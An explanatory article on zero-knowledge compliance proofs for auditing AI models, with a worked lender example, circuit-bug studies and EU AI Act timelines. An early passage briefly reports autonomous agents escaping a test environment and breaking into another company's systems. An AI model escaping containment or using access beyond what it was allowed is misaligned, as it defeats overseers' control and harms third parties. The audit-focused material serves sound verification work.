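# Completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge in cryptographic compliance proofs for AI models

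## What a compliance proof is and what its three properties promise

A compliance proof is a cryptographic proof that an AI model, its training or its outputs satisfy a stated rule. The developer, who keeps the model and data secret, produces the proof. An auditor, such as a regulator, an outside evaluator or a customer, checks it without seeing the training data or the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Compliance proofs are built on zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers have studied since the 1980s, and their usefulness depends on three properties. Completeness means that a developer who complies can produce a proof that the auditor will accept. Soundness means that a noncompliant developer can almost never do so. Zero-knowledge means that the auditor learns nothing beyond whether the rule is satisfied.

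### The conflict over access

Auditors want to look inside models, and companies mostly do not want them to. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls this an unresolved tug-of-war and describes a recent case. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

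The companies have good reasons to be reluctant. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders who could only query a model have worked out its characteristics, extracted training data and trained copies of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to have deep access to non-public information, but accepts that many of the details are legitimately confidential. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) observes that the EU's AI Act requires evidence of compliance for high-risk systems, but that handing over training data often conflicts with data-protection law and with contracts.

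To protect company secrets without cryptography, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors on such terms. The comparison with finance is imperfect, however. Garg, Goel and colleagues remark in *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?* that a financial auditor certifies the same balance sheet that everyone then reads. An AI auditor certifies a model, but the public receives only the model's outputs, so it is hard to catch a company that swaps the model after the audit. The audited company also pays the auditor. A non-disclosure agreement addresses secrecy but solves neither of these problems, so the case for compliance proofs rests at least as much on tying the verdict to one particular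 model as on keeping that model secret.

Experiments by Goyal and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing more of the model. An auditor who can trust the answers may therefore need no privileged access. In a second task, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent, and access to the model's internals was decisive. A compliance proof is meant for this second situation, in which the developer may be lying about what the model did.

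### A lender with a secret model

A small example makes the parts easier to see. A lender has a secret model that takes two numbers about each applicant, x1 and x2, and computes the score

3·x1 − 2·x2 − 1.

The lender approves every applicant with a score of zero or more and denies the rest. To check this rule, a regulator publishes an audit set of four test applicants, each with the decision that the regulator regards as correct.

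| Applicant | x1, x2 | Score | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 3 | approve | approve |
| B | 1, 2 | −2 | deny | deny |
| C | 1, 1 | 0 | approve | approve |
| D | 0, 1 | −3 | deny | approve |

The model errs once, on applicant D. The rule allows at most one error in four, so the model complies, with nothing to spare.

If the lender tried to show this by handing over the scores, the auditor would know that the secret formula gives 3 for A, −2 for B and 0 for C, which is three equations in three unknowns. A and C differ only by one unit of x1, so the first weight is 3 − 0 = 3. B and C differ only by one unit of x2, so the second is −2 − 0 = −2. The constant must then be −1, which gives the auditor the whole model. Handing over only the decisions would leak the model more slowly, and it would also leave the auditor unsure whether the decisions came from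 the lender's real model.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same predicament for an insurer whose model decides claims. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three tasks: proving that a model came out of a declared training procedure, proving that a single output came from a declared model, and proving a test result. The lender and the insurer need to prove a test result.

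### What the lender publishes and what it keeps

The statement is the public claim that the lender wants to prove. It contains the four applicants with their correct decisions, the limit of one error, and a commitment to the model, which the next paragraph explains. The witness is the secret evidence that makes the statement true. It consists of the weights 3, −2 and −1 and the randomness used in the commitment. The relation is the yes-or-no test that connects the two. Here, it requires that the weights match the commitment and misjudge at most one of the four applicants. Anyone with both the statement and the witness could run this test by hand, but the auditor has only the statement, so it needs the proof to check the claim.

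A commitment is a short string that fixes a secret value without revealing it. To make one, the lender runs a public algorithm on its weights and a freshly drawn random string ρ, and publishes the output:

com = Commit(weights; ρ).

A commitment needs two qualities. The first, hiding, means that com reveals nothing about the weights, and ρ ensures this. Suppose the lender left ρ out and published only a hash of the weights (a fixed-length fingerprint that anybody can compute from the input). An auditor who guessed that the three weights were whole numbers from −10 to 10 would have 21 × 21 × 21 = 9,261 candidates, and could hash them all in well under a second to see which one matched. Including a long random ρ makes that search infeasible.

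The other quality, binding, means that the lender cannot feasibly present a different set of weights later as the contents of the same com. A real model may have billions of weights and the string perhaps a few dozen characters, so a great many models must share each string, but the lender has no practical way to find two models that share one.

Binding prevents the lender from later claiming that it committed to a different model, but it does not ensure that the lender uses the committed model on real applicants. Luck and colleagues explain that the customer needs a further proof with each decision, showing that the decision came from the model in the published commitment. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on such proofs for language models, in which the provider commits to a model once and then proves for each response that the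 model produced it. One use it suggests is checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. If a rule concerns training, the developer also commits to the training data, and the relation covers both commitments.

### From questions to a single message

The idea of proving a statement without revealing anything else comes from *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985). The usual formal notion of a proof was a written text that any reader could check. They added proofs that work like an explanation in class, where listeners can ask questions, and accepted a very small chance that a listener is convinced of something false. They then studied how much a proof must reveal besides the truth of the theorem, and found a problem in number theory for which it need reveal essentially nothing more. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their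 Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, later extended this result to every statement in NP, assuming that secure encryption exists. NP is the class of claims that somebody with the right evidence could check quickly. It includes the lender's claim and claims of compliance with any rule that a computer can check efficiently against the weights and data.

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) describes a protocol that, in a toy version, shows how a prover can convince a verifier by answering questions. The toy version uses remainders after division by 7. The squares of the numbers 1 to 6 leave the remainders 1, 2 and 4, and the prover claims that 3 is not among them. The verifier secretly picks a number, squares it, and flips a coin. On heads it sends the square as it is, and on tails it first multiplies the square by 3. The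 prover must say how the coin fell. If the claim is true, this is easy, because multiplying by 3 turns 1, 2 and 4 into 3, 6 and 5, and the two sets do not overlap. If the prover had instead made the claim about 2, which is a square, the verifier would have multiplied by 2 on tails. The result would still have been 1, 2 or 4, so the prover would have had to guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

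With a modulus of 7, the verifier could work out for itself which numbers are squares. With a very large modulus that it cannot factor, it has no known quick way to tell squares from non-squares, so the prover's answers become informative. A verifier that deviates from the protocol and sends 42 learns whether 42 is a square modulo that number, which it may have been unable to compute. The protocol is therefore convincing but leaks information, and achieving zero-knowledge required a more careful one.

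A proof that depends on questions is interactive, and it convinces only the party that asked them. A regulator knows whether it drew its questions at random, but a customer who reads the transcript a year later cannot rule out that the lender and regulator arranged them beforehand. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) defines a non-interactive proof as one in which the only message is one from the prover. The standard way to get one is the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, in which the developer computes each question itself by hashing the statement and the messages it has written so far. The developer has to settle a message before it can know the next question, and any reader can recompute the hash to confirm that the developer did not pick a convenient question. Anyone can then check the proof at any time, which appeals to Garg and colleagues because the audited company pays the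 auditor. Peng and colleagues add that checking usually takes far less computation than proving and never uses the witness.

Proofs and arguments differ in how powerful a cheater they protect the auditor against. A proof, in the strict sense, is sound against any cheater, even one with unlimited computing power. An argument is a protocol in which the verifier's confidence rests on an assumption, most often that the prover cannot solve some hard computational problem. *Sorting out zero-knowledge* (Brassard and Crépeau, 1990) introduced the term, but *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1988) had already developed protocols of this sort. As Thaler explains the difference, an argument for a false statement can exist, as long as finding it would take an enormous amount of computing.

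One reason to accept the weaker guarantee is secrecy. Brassard and Crépeau explain that a strict proof probably cannot offer perfect secrecy for NP statements in general, meaning secrecy that no amount of computing can break, whereas an argument can. Compliance proofs that use a short commitment have to be arguments in practice, because a lender with unlimited computing power could publish com for a bad model and then find a good model with the same com. The general-purpose systems that developers now use are accordingly arguments, and the term "compliance proof" covers them too. The best-known family, and the one Anthropic works with, is the zk-SNARK, a zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, where "succinct" means that the proof is short.

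Brassard and Crépeau also noticed that the two sides of an audit would have different amounts of time to break a computational assumption. A developer that wants to cheat in an interactive argument must break the assumption while the session is running, so an attack that takes months of supercomputer time is no use to it. An auditor that wants to learn what a transcript hides can keep the transcript and work on it for years, if only a computational assumption protects it. The non-interactive form removes the developer's time limit, because the developer can spend as long as it likes on its one message before sending it.

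### Whom each property protects

Any two of the three properties are easy to achieve without the third. An auditor who rejects every proof is never fooled and learns nothing, but also rejects honest lenders' proofs. An auditor who accepts every proof never rejects an honest lender's proof and also learns nothing, but can be fooled by a dishonest one. A lender who publishes its weights and ρ lets the auditor check everything, but no longer keeps them secret. Achieving all three properties together is hard, and different people are harmed depending on which one fails.

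Completeness protects the honest developer. If the lender's model complies and both the lender and the auditor follow the protocol, the auditor should accept the proof. Luck and colleagues require that the auditor always accept, while the original 1985 definition requires only that it accept with probability very close to one. Once a regulator requires a valid proof to do business, a compliant lender that cannot produce one is shut out of the market, just as a cheating lender would be.

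Soundness protects the auditor and, through the auditor, the public. Suppose the lender changes the constant in its formula from −1 to −2. The scores become 2, −3, −1 and −4, so the model now wrongly denies C as well as D. Two errors in four break the rule, and under a sound protocol the lender has almost no chance of convincing the auditor that this model complies, whatever messages it sends. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the verifier need not trust the prover or know what program the prover is running. In an interactive proof, the verifier only needs to trust its own coin tosses. The applicants have the most at stake, but they take no part in the protocol and will probably never see the proof.

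Zero-knowledge protects the developer's weights and the people in the training data, such as past borrowers whose repayment records shaped the model and who were not consulted about the audit. The regulator learns that the lender's model makes at most one error on the audit set, but not that it errs on D, or even that it errs at all. Cryptographers define "learns nothing beyond the statement" using a simulator, a hypothetical algorithm that produces convincing transcripts without the witness. As Brassard and Crépeau point out, when the prover's computing power is limited, a successful proof also shows that the prover knows why the statement is true. This does not harm the lender, since it amounts to admitting that it has a compliant model.

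Luck and colleagues note that if the weights are already public, the developer can drop both the zero-knowledge property and the commitment to the weights. This reduces the computation needed for the proof, and the soundness guarantees still apply.

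## Turning a compliance rule into a statement that can be proved

Completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge are all defined relative to the relation, the test that the witness has to pass, and not to the law that prompted the audit. Whoever writes the relation therefore decides what "compliant" means, and a valid proof of the wrong relation does not establish compliance with the law. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a benefit open to anyone who earns less than $30,000. The threshold is public, the citizen's income is the witness, and the relation is a single comparison. A proof shows only that the citizen knows a number below 30,000. To show that this number is the citizen's income, the relation must also require, say, a tax office's digital signature on it.

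### Three rules as formulas

Write f(x) for the decision of a model with weights w on applicant x, with 1 for approve and 0 for deny. The audit set has n applicants x1, …, xn, whose correct decisions are y1, …, yn. A rule that caps the error rate at τ is then

(number of applicants i with f(xi) ≠ yi) / n ≤ τ.

For the lender, n is 4 and τ is 1/4. The relation must also require com = Commit(w; ρ), because otherwise the lender could prove the claim about a model it invented for the proof. The formula covers only the four applicants in the audit set, and whether the result holds for other people is a separate, statistical question.

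A common fairness rule is demographic parity, which compares how often the model approves the members of two groups, G and H:

| approvals in G / size of G − approvals in H / size of H | ≤ ε.

Suppose that applicants A and C live in one district and B and D in another. The lender's model approves A and C and denies B and D, so the gap is 1, the largest possible. This model complied with the error rule, but it fails the gap rule for every ε below 1. A model that copied all the regulator's decisions would still have a gap of 1/2, since the regulator wants both applicants approved in the first district but only D in the second. A model that approves everyone passes both rules, with one error (B) and a gap of 0.

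Equalized odds, another definition of fairness, compares the two groups' error rates separately for people who deserve approval and people who do not. The model that copies the regulator's decisions makes no errors, so it passes equalized odds even if it fails demographic parity at, for example, ε = 0.2. A law that only forbids discrimination does not specify which formula applies, so somebody has to choose one before a programmer can write the relation.

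A rule about training needs a different kind of formula. Let D be the training data, r the public random choices made along the way and Train the agreed procedure. The relation requires

w = Train(D; r), com_w = Commit(w; ρ) and com_D = Commit(D; σ),

where ρ and σ are the secret random strings in the two commitments. In words, the committed model is the output of this procedure on the committed data. For a neural network, Train is usually stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small batch of examples, works out in which direction each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves it slightly:

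new w = old w + η · Δw,

where η is a small step size. The relation has to check every step from the first weights to the last. Even then it establishes only where the model came from. Data that the developer stole or that leaves out half the population would satisfy it equally well, so a rule about the content of the data needs a further test on D.

### Chaining a proof of training to an audit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, which combines a proof about training with a proof about whatever the auditor wants to know. In the first stage, the developer commits to each training example, sorts the commitments and publishes them. A public source of random bits then sets the order of the examples in training, because a developer who chose the order could use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model. The developer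 trains the model, makes zk-SNARKs for the training steps one batch at a time, and publishes them with a commitment to the final weights.

In the second stage, the auditor sends a function F of the data and the weights. The developer computes F and publishes the result, along with a proof that it ran F on the values inside the earlier commitments. The proof includes a fresh hash of the weights, which would not match if the developer had switched models. This second proof alone would show the auditor only that some model and some data together give the published result. Because the first proof shares the same commitments, it also shows that the model came from that data.

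The team tested image classifiers and a small recommender system. On the largest classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 47 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. For full training runs, they trained the models but estimated the cost of the proofs. The cheapest run that came within one percentage point of ordinary accuracy would have cost $282 to prove. Auditing a set of 1,020 flower photographs cost $108, whether the audit checked for a copyright holder's image or computed statistics about the items. These models were very small even by 2024 standards, but the two-stage design does not depend on model size.

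The copyright audit shows how a legal question changes when it is written as a function. Its F extracts numerical features from every training image and checks that they are all dissimilar to the features of the copyright holder's image. A court would also consider licences and exceptions, and its standard of similarity might differ from the one F uses. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues present their audits as proofs of concept that need to be combined with other work on transparency.

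The choice of F also determines how much zero-knowledge protects the developer. The auditor learns nothing beyond the output of F, but F could be a function that outputs the training data, in which case the protocol would reveal that data while working as designed. The researchers respond that a developer may decline to take part in such an audit, so the two sides have to negotiate F before they run the protocol.

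ZKAudit also starts from the committed data. It does not protect against tampering with the data beforehand, and it reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights. The team suggests adding proofs from other systems to show that the data are genuine and that the developer prepared them correctly. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, describe a complete chain of proofs, from checking the raw data to proving that a model no longer reflects a deleted record. Each step would include a proof that its input was the committed output of the previous step. They found no implementation of the whole chain, and they identify the cleaning and selection of raw data as a stage that current pipelines cannot fully verify.

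### From an accepted proof to a legal verdict

In *Show Me You Comply*, Scaramuzza and colleagues build proofs of this kind into the audit process. Their framework, ZKMLOps, is named after machine-learning operations, the engineering practice of running models in production. In their example, which is similar to the lender's case, a financial institution must show an auditing company that its credit scores come from an approved neural network.

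The process begins with a letter from the auditor. The institution's engineers then write a specification that records the purpose of the audit, the stage of the model's life it concerns, the proof system they have chosen and the weaknesses they accept in it. In the example, they accept that a large quantum computer could break the system, because the proof only has to stay relevant for five to ten years. The software then generates the cryptographic parameters, gives the auditor a verification key, makes the proof and checks it. Every proof includes two public values: a hash of the compiled circuit together with the weights, and a short fingerprint of the set of approved inputs. These prevent the institution from replacing the model or using an applicant outside the approved set without being detected.

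If the check succeeds, the software returns "compliant", and the auditor knows that the declared model produced the score from an approved input. An unfair model would also pass if the institution ran it honestly. Scaramuzza and colleagues say that before issuing a certificate, the auditor must also find out where the approved inputs came from, confirm that the model in production is the one in the proof, and decide whether the proved statement matches the property that the regulator requires. That last decision is a matter of legal interpretation, which cryptography can't help with.

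ZKMLOps tested only proofs of single outputs. For a credit model with about 7,800 weights, generating a proof took 0.74 seconds on a desktop computer and checking it took 0.15 seconds. Workflows for fairness and robustness were left to future work, so the paper demonstrates an audit procedure more than compliance with any particular law.

These papers most often discuss the EU's AI Act, whose duties differ a good deal in how well they convert into relations. Accuracy converts easily once someone sets a threshold. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a regulator or standards body could define this for consumer loans as at most one error in four on a given audit set. A requirement that training data be representative takes more decisions, because someone must specify the population, the relevant characteristics and the permitted deviation, but it can then also be checked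 by a calculation on D.

Human oversight is much harder to turn into a provable statement. The duty requires that people can effectively supervise the system, which depends on whether the reviewer understands the score, has time to question it and has the authority to overrule it. None of these is a function of the weights or the data. A lender could prove that every denial carries a loan officer's digital signature, which would be useful evidence, but the proof would be equally valid if the officer signed two hundred denials an hour without reading them. Duties to manage risk pose the same difficulty, because a proof can show that a document existed on a certain date but not that anyone thought carefully while writing it.

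These duties do not yet apply to most high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, though papers in this field sometimes write as if they did. Scaramuzza and colleagues, for example, write that the Act has been enforced since June 2024, which is the date of the regulation itself. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, reports that the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments in June 2026, and argues that the changes are largely cosmetic and mainly provide more time. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the amending regulation postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for other high-risk systems to August 2028. The duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight did not change. The duty to tell people that they are dealing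 with an AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Developers of high-risk systems therefore have about a year or more before they must provide the kind of evidence that compliance proofs might supply, and the Act still contains the vague wording that makes this evidence hard to produce.

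### The lender's rule in arithmetic modulo 97

Once everyone agrees on a relation, a programmer has to express it as a circuit, a list of equations that a proof system can check. The equations may use only addition and multiplication in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Real systems use primes with dozens of digits. They also have to scale and round fractional weights to whole numbers, which can cause trouble for an honest developer. The lender's weights are already whole numbers, and 97 is a large enough prime for the example.

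This field has no negative numbers, so 96 represents −1. This works because 96 + 1 = 97, which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 97. The weights 3, −2 and −1 become 3, 95 and 96. For applicant D, with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the score is 3·0 + 95·1 + 96 = 191. Dividing 191 by 97 leaves remainder 94, which represents −3.

The lender approves scores of zero or more, but the elements of a field have no order, so 94 could be a large positive number or a small negative one. By convention, programmers read 0 to 48 as non-negative and 49 to 96 as negative. Addition and multiplication don't depend on this convention, so the circuit needs extra equations to enforce it.

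One way to write them is as follows. For each applicant with score s, the lender supplies a secret decision b, and the circuit requires

b·(b − 1) = 0,

which only 0 and 1 satisfy. The circuit then computes

t = b·s + (1 − b)·(−s − 1).

If the lender approves (b = 1), then t is the score itself. If it denies (b = 0), then t is −s − 1, which is zero or more exactly when the score is negative. In both cases, an honest decision makes t a small non-negative number, and the circuit confirms this with a range check. The lender supplies five secret bits r0 to r4, each of which must satisfy r·(r − 1) = 0, and the circuit requires

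t = r0 + 2·r1 + 4·r2 + 8·r3 + 16·r4.

Five bits can only make numbers from 0 to 31, so t must lie in that range.

| Applicant | Score | Score modulo 97 | b | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | −2 | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | −3 | 94 | 0 | 2 |

If the lender falsely claimed that D was approved, t would be 94, which is too large to write in five bits. For every score from −32 to 31, exactly one value of b passes the check.

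Counting the errors is then simple. The regulator wants A, C and D approved and B denied, so the number of errors is

E = (1 − bA) + bB + (1 − bC) + (1 − bD),

and the rule is E·(E − 1) = 0, which allows 0 or 1. The honest lender has E = 1. The equation holds for both permitted values, which is why the auditor does not find out whether the model errs at all.

The weights need range checks too. If the lender could use a weight of 49 for x1, multiplying it by applicant A's x1 of 2 would give 98, which is 1 modulo 97. A score that is huge in the model the lender runs would then be tiny in the circuit. Limiting each weight to four bits, from −8 to 7, keeps every true score on the audit set between −32 and 28, so none can wrap around. The circuit now has 52 equations, not counting those that recompute the commitment. Nine of them compute scores, restrict decisions to 0 or 1 and count errors, and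 the other 43 keep numbers in range.

Division needs similar work. To prove a whole-number division of a by c, ZKAudit has the developer supply the quotient b and remainder r, and checks that a = b·c + r. Without range checks on the quotient and remainder, this equation does not guarantee the correct result. In arithmetic modulo 97, for example, the equation for dividing 7 by 2 holds for quotient 3 and remainder 1, but also for quotient 52 and remainder 0, because 2·52 = 104, which equals 7 modulo 97.

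### Circuits that are too loose or too tight

Suppose the programmer forgets the range check on t. Another lender, with weights 0, 0 and −1, scores everyone −1 and denies everyone, which is wrong for A, C and D. In the circuit each score is 96, and without the range check no equation connects the score with b. The lender sets b = 1 for all four people, as if 96 were a non-negative score. The only remaining error is B, so E = 1 and the auditor accepts. The lender could also set each b to the regulator's preferred decision and prove that a model that denies everyone makes no errors.

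Programmers call such a circuit under-constrained. The lender does hold a witness that satisfies every equation, so the proof system has not failed, but the compliance proof is unsound because the equations no longer express the rule. A range check that allows too many values has the same effect. Seven bits can represent every number from 0 to 96, so a seven-bit check on t would exclude nothing.

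The opposite mistake is an over-constrained circuit. If the programmer allows t only one bit, t must be 0 or 1, and the circuit admits only scores from −2 to 1. The honest lender gives applicant A a score of 3. No values of b and t satisfy the equations, so the lender has no valid witness and cannot make a proof, even though its model complies. The proof system loses completeness, and the auditor cannot tell this lender from one whose model breaks the rule.

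Over-constrained circuits are easier to notice than under-constrained ones. An honest developer will run into the error as soon as a legitimate model hits the missing case. But an under-constrained circuit may work for honest developers for years, because the fault appears only when someone deliberately submits a witness that the normal software would never produce.

### What testing has found in real circuits

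In *ZKFUZZ*, Takahashi, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for both mistakes by fuzzing, which means running software on many automatically generated inputs. They tested circuits written in Circom, a popular programming language in which a developer writes a program that computes the witness and also writes the constraints that the proof system will check. The two should agree. A circuit is over-constrained if the constraints reject a result, including its intermediate values, that the program can produce. It is under-constrained if the constraints accept an output that the program would never produce from the given input. Deciding whether a circuit has either fault is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every circuit.

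Their tool, zkFuzz, searches for over-constrained circuits by running the program on many inputs and testing the results against the constraints. To find under-constrained ones, it roughly imitates a cheating developer by altering the program at random, running the altered version and looking for a different output that the constraints still accept. It keeps and recombines the alterations that come closest to satisfying the constraints. It draws half of its random values from just below the prime, where values represent small negative numbers, because many bugs occur there.

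zkFuzz found 85 bugs in 452 real circuits and raised no false alarms. Of those bugs, 59 were new, and developers had confirmed 39 of the new ones and fixed 14 by the time the paper came out. The best of the older tools found 63 bugs and raised 74 false alarms. All the tools in the comparison together found 88 bugs, so zkFuzz missed three of them. The circuits may also contain bugs that no tool detected, and their number is unknown.

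Several of the bugs closely resemble the lender's missing range check. In the researchers' small example, which uses arithmetic modulo 11, a library function that halves a number accepted 9 as half of 7, because 2·9 = 18 leaves remainder 7 when divided by 11. A passport project split the day of the month into tens and units without limiting the digits, so the 4th could be written as zero tens and 4 units or as one ten and −6 units.

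In just over half of the bugs, the developer had written an instruction that stops the program when something is wrong but had not added a matching constraint. If the lender's software contained the line "stop if an approved score is negative", it would stop an honest lender's program, but a dishonest lender could delete the line and keep running the program. Takahashi and colleagues mention an earlier under-constrained circuit in zkSync, a system for processing cryptocurrency transactions, that put $1.9 billion at risk.

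*Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits* (Chaliasos, Al-Fath and Donaldson, 2025) adds a further category, correctness errors, in which the program and the constraints agree with each other but both are wrong. For example, both might add two numbers that the developer meant to multiply. In the lender's case, a programmer might approve only scores above zero instead of zero or more. Applicant C, whose score is exactly zero, would then count as a denial, and the compliant lender would fail with two errors. Comparing the program with the constraints cannot reveal this mistake. The tester needs an independent account of what the circuit was supposed to do, which for a compliance proof means going back to the rule.

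The team could check zk-regex, a library that turns text-search patterns into circuits, against Python's standard pattern-matching module, which does the same job. They generated patterns and test strings, ran both programs on them, and investigated every disagreement. Running the fuzzer for an hour a day over one week found 13 bugs, all of which the library's developers confirmed. Eight were completeness errors and five were correctness errors. The team did not try forged witnesses, so the absence of soundness errors in these results is not evidence that the library has none.

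These studies tested circuits for cryptocurrency, identity and e-mail, so their bug counts do not carry over directly to AI models. However, in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that circomlib-ml, a well-known collection of Circom building blocks for neural networks, left out checks needed for soundness. They had to add these checks before they could use it in their experiments.

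### How many checks are enough

Xue and colleagues mainly study the opposite problem, checks that a circuit doesn't need. They examined ezkl and zkml, two frameworks that automatically compile trained models into circuits. (ZKMLOps uses ezkl for its credit example.) These frameworks build circuits from ready-made parts, each of which includes all the checks it would need on its own. One layer of a network may check that a value lies between 0 and 1,000 and the next that the same value lies between 0 and 500, which makes the first check unnecessary. The extra checks don't weaken soundness, but they increase proving time.

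Removing checks safely is difficult because two checks may each be redundant only while the other is present. The paper gives the example of the equation x + y = 10, with one check that x lies between 0 and 10 and another that y does. Either check follows from the equation and the other check. If both are removed, x = −5 and y = 15 satisfy the equation. In the lender's field, these values are 92 and 15, which add up to 107, or 10 modulo 97. The tool records which constraints establish each fact about each value. It deletes a check only if everything the check enforced still follows from the remaining constraints, and it rejects circular arguments.

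They tried it on seven kinds of neural network, six of them compiled with both frameworks, in circuits of up to 25.3 million constraints. On average it removed 25.5% of the constraints and cut proving time by 33.4%. The largest reduction in constraints was 48.7%, for a network that processes text one word at a time, and its proving time fell by 43.7%. A small language model and an image classifier, both compiled with ezkl, each lost a little under a quarter of their constraints, but proving became 72.8% faster for the language model and only 4.1% faster for the classifier. The savings differ because these proof systems arrange values in a table and proving time depends mostly on the number of columns, so removing constraints saves much time only when it eliminates a whole column or a whole type of constraint.

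Older optimizers, which look for duplicated or inactive constraints, removed at most 0.4% in the same study. An exact method that tests every possible deduction finished within a day on only one circuit, a small one with 116 constraints. It took 11.4 hours to reach the answer that the new tool found in 0.06 seconds.

The trimmed circuit accepts exactly the same witnesses as the original. A developer can therefore reduce the computation needed for proofs without accidentally introducing a loophole, but any existing loophole remains. If the lender's programmer had forgotten the range check on t, the optimized circuit would still certify the model that denies everyone.

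## Completeness and the ways a compliant system can still fail to get a proof

A proof system for a relation R is perfectly complete if, for every statement X and witness W that satisfy R together,

Pr[the auditor accepts X when the honest prover holds W] = 1.

The probability is over the random choices both sides make during the protocol, and "honest" means that both follow it. The guarantee applies to every pair separately, so a system that worked for all but one compliant lender would not qualify. Some protocols allow a small completeness error δ and require only a probability of at least 1 − δ. This rarely matters if the prover can try again with fresh randomness. With δ at 1 in 100, three attempts would all fail about one time in a million.

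Informal definitions of completeness often leave out the witness. *JSTprove* (Gold, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit for proving the outputs of neural networks, states that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition for proofs of training that gives the prover the witness as a private input. The second definition is more accurate because a statement can stay true after the developer has lost the evidence for it, and completeness then no longer guarantees that the developer can prove it.

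### The honest lender's run

The lender with the weights 3, −2 and −1 first draws ρ and publishes com = Commit(weights; ρ). It then runs its model on the four applicants in arithmetic modulo 97 and writes down every value the circuit uses. For applicant D, for example, t is 2, so r1 is 1 and the other four bits are 0. For the range checks on the weights, the lender adds 8 to each weight, which gives 11, 6 and 7, and writes each result in four bits. It ends up with 47 secret numbers, not counting ρ.

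All 52 equations hold because of how the lender calculated these numbers. Every b and every bit is 0 or 1. The model makes one error, and 1·(1 − 1) = 0. Running Commit again on the same weights and ρ gives the same com, because the algorithm has no other input.

The auditor cannot see the numbers, so it checks the equations through challenges. Take the equation b·(b − 1) = 0. The lender picks a random number m as a mask, calculates u = (2b − 1)·m and v = m², and commits to b, m, u and v. It uses a type of commitment that lets anyone add up committed values, or multiply them by public numbers, without opening them. The auditor sends a random challenge z, and the lender answers with

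f = b·z + m.

The auditor uses the commitments to confirm that the lender formed f correctly and that u·z + v equals f·(f − z). Multiplying out the second expression gives

f·(f − z) = b·(b − 1)·z² + (2b − 1)·m·z + m².

Since b is 0 or 1, the z² term disappears, leaving u·z + v. For applicant A, b is 1. If the lender picks m = 20, then u is 20 and v is 400, or 12 modulo 97. If the auditor sends z = 5, the lender answers f = 25. Then f·(f − z) is 25·20 = 500 and u·z + v is 20·5 + 12 = 112, and both equal 15 modulo 97.

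The honest lender would have passed with any other challenge too, because the two sides are the same polynomial in z. The same is true in the non-interactive version, where z comes from a hash. Practical systems combine very large numbers of equations into a few identities of this kind, and an honest prover passes them for the same reason.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The claim that a compliant system always yields a valid proof holds when the system satisfies the encoded relation and the prover still has the witness and follows the protocol. A system can comply with the rule without satisfying the relation. If the lender multiplied all its weights by 3, to get 9, −6 and −3, every score would triple and every decision would stay the same. But the circuit accepts only weights from −8 to 7, so the lender could not produce a proof. The circuit is over-constrained relative to the rule,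 even though the programmer had a good reason for the limit.

The definition also sets no limit on time, memory or money, so a proof system can be complete even if a developer lacks the resources to produce a proof. Gold and colleagues tested their toolkit on a laptop with 36 GB of memory. For a network with 1.8 million parameters that classifies images of 84 by 84 pixels, turning the model into a circuit took 44 minutes and making a proof took 27 seconds. For images of 112 by 112 pixels, the network had 3.2 million parameters, and the laptop ran out of memory before it finished the circuit.

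### Whole numbers and floating-point numbers

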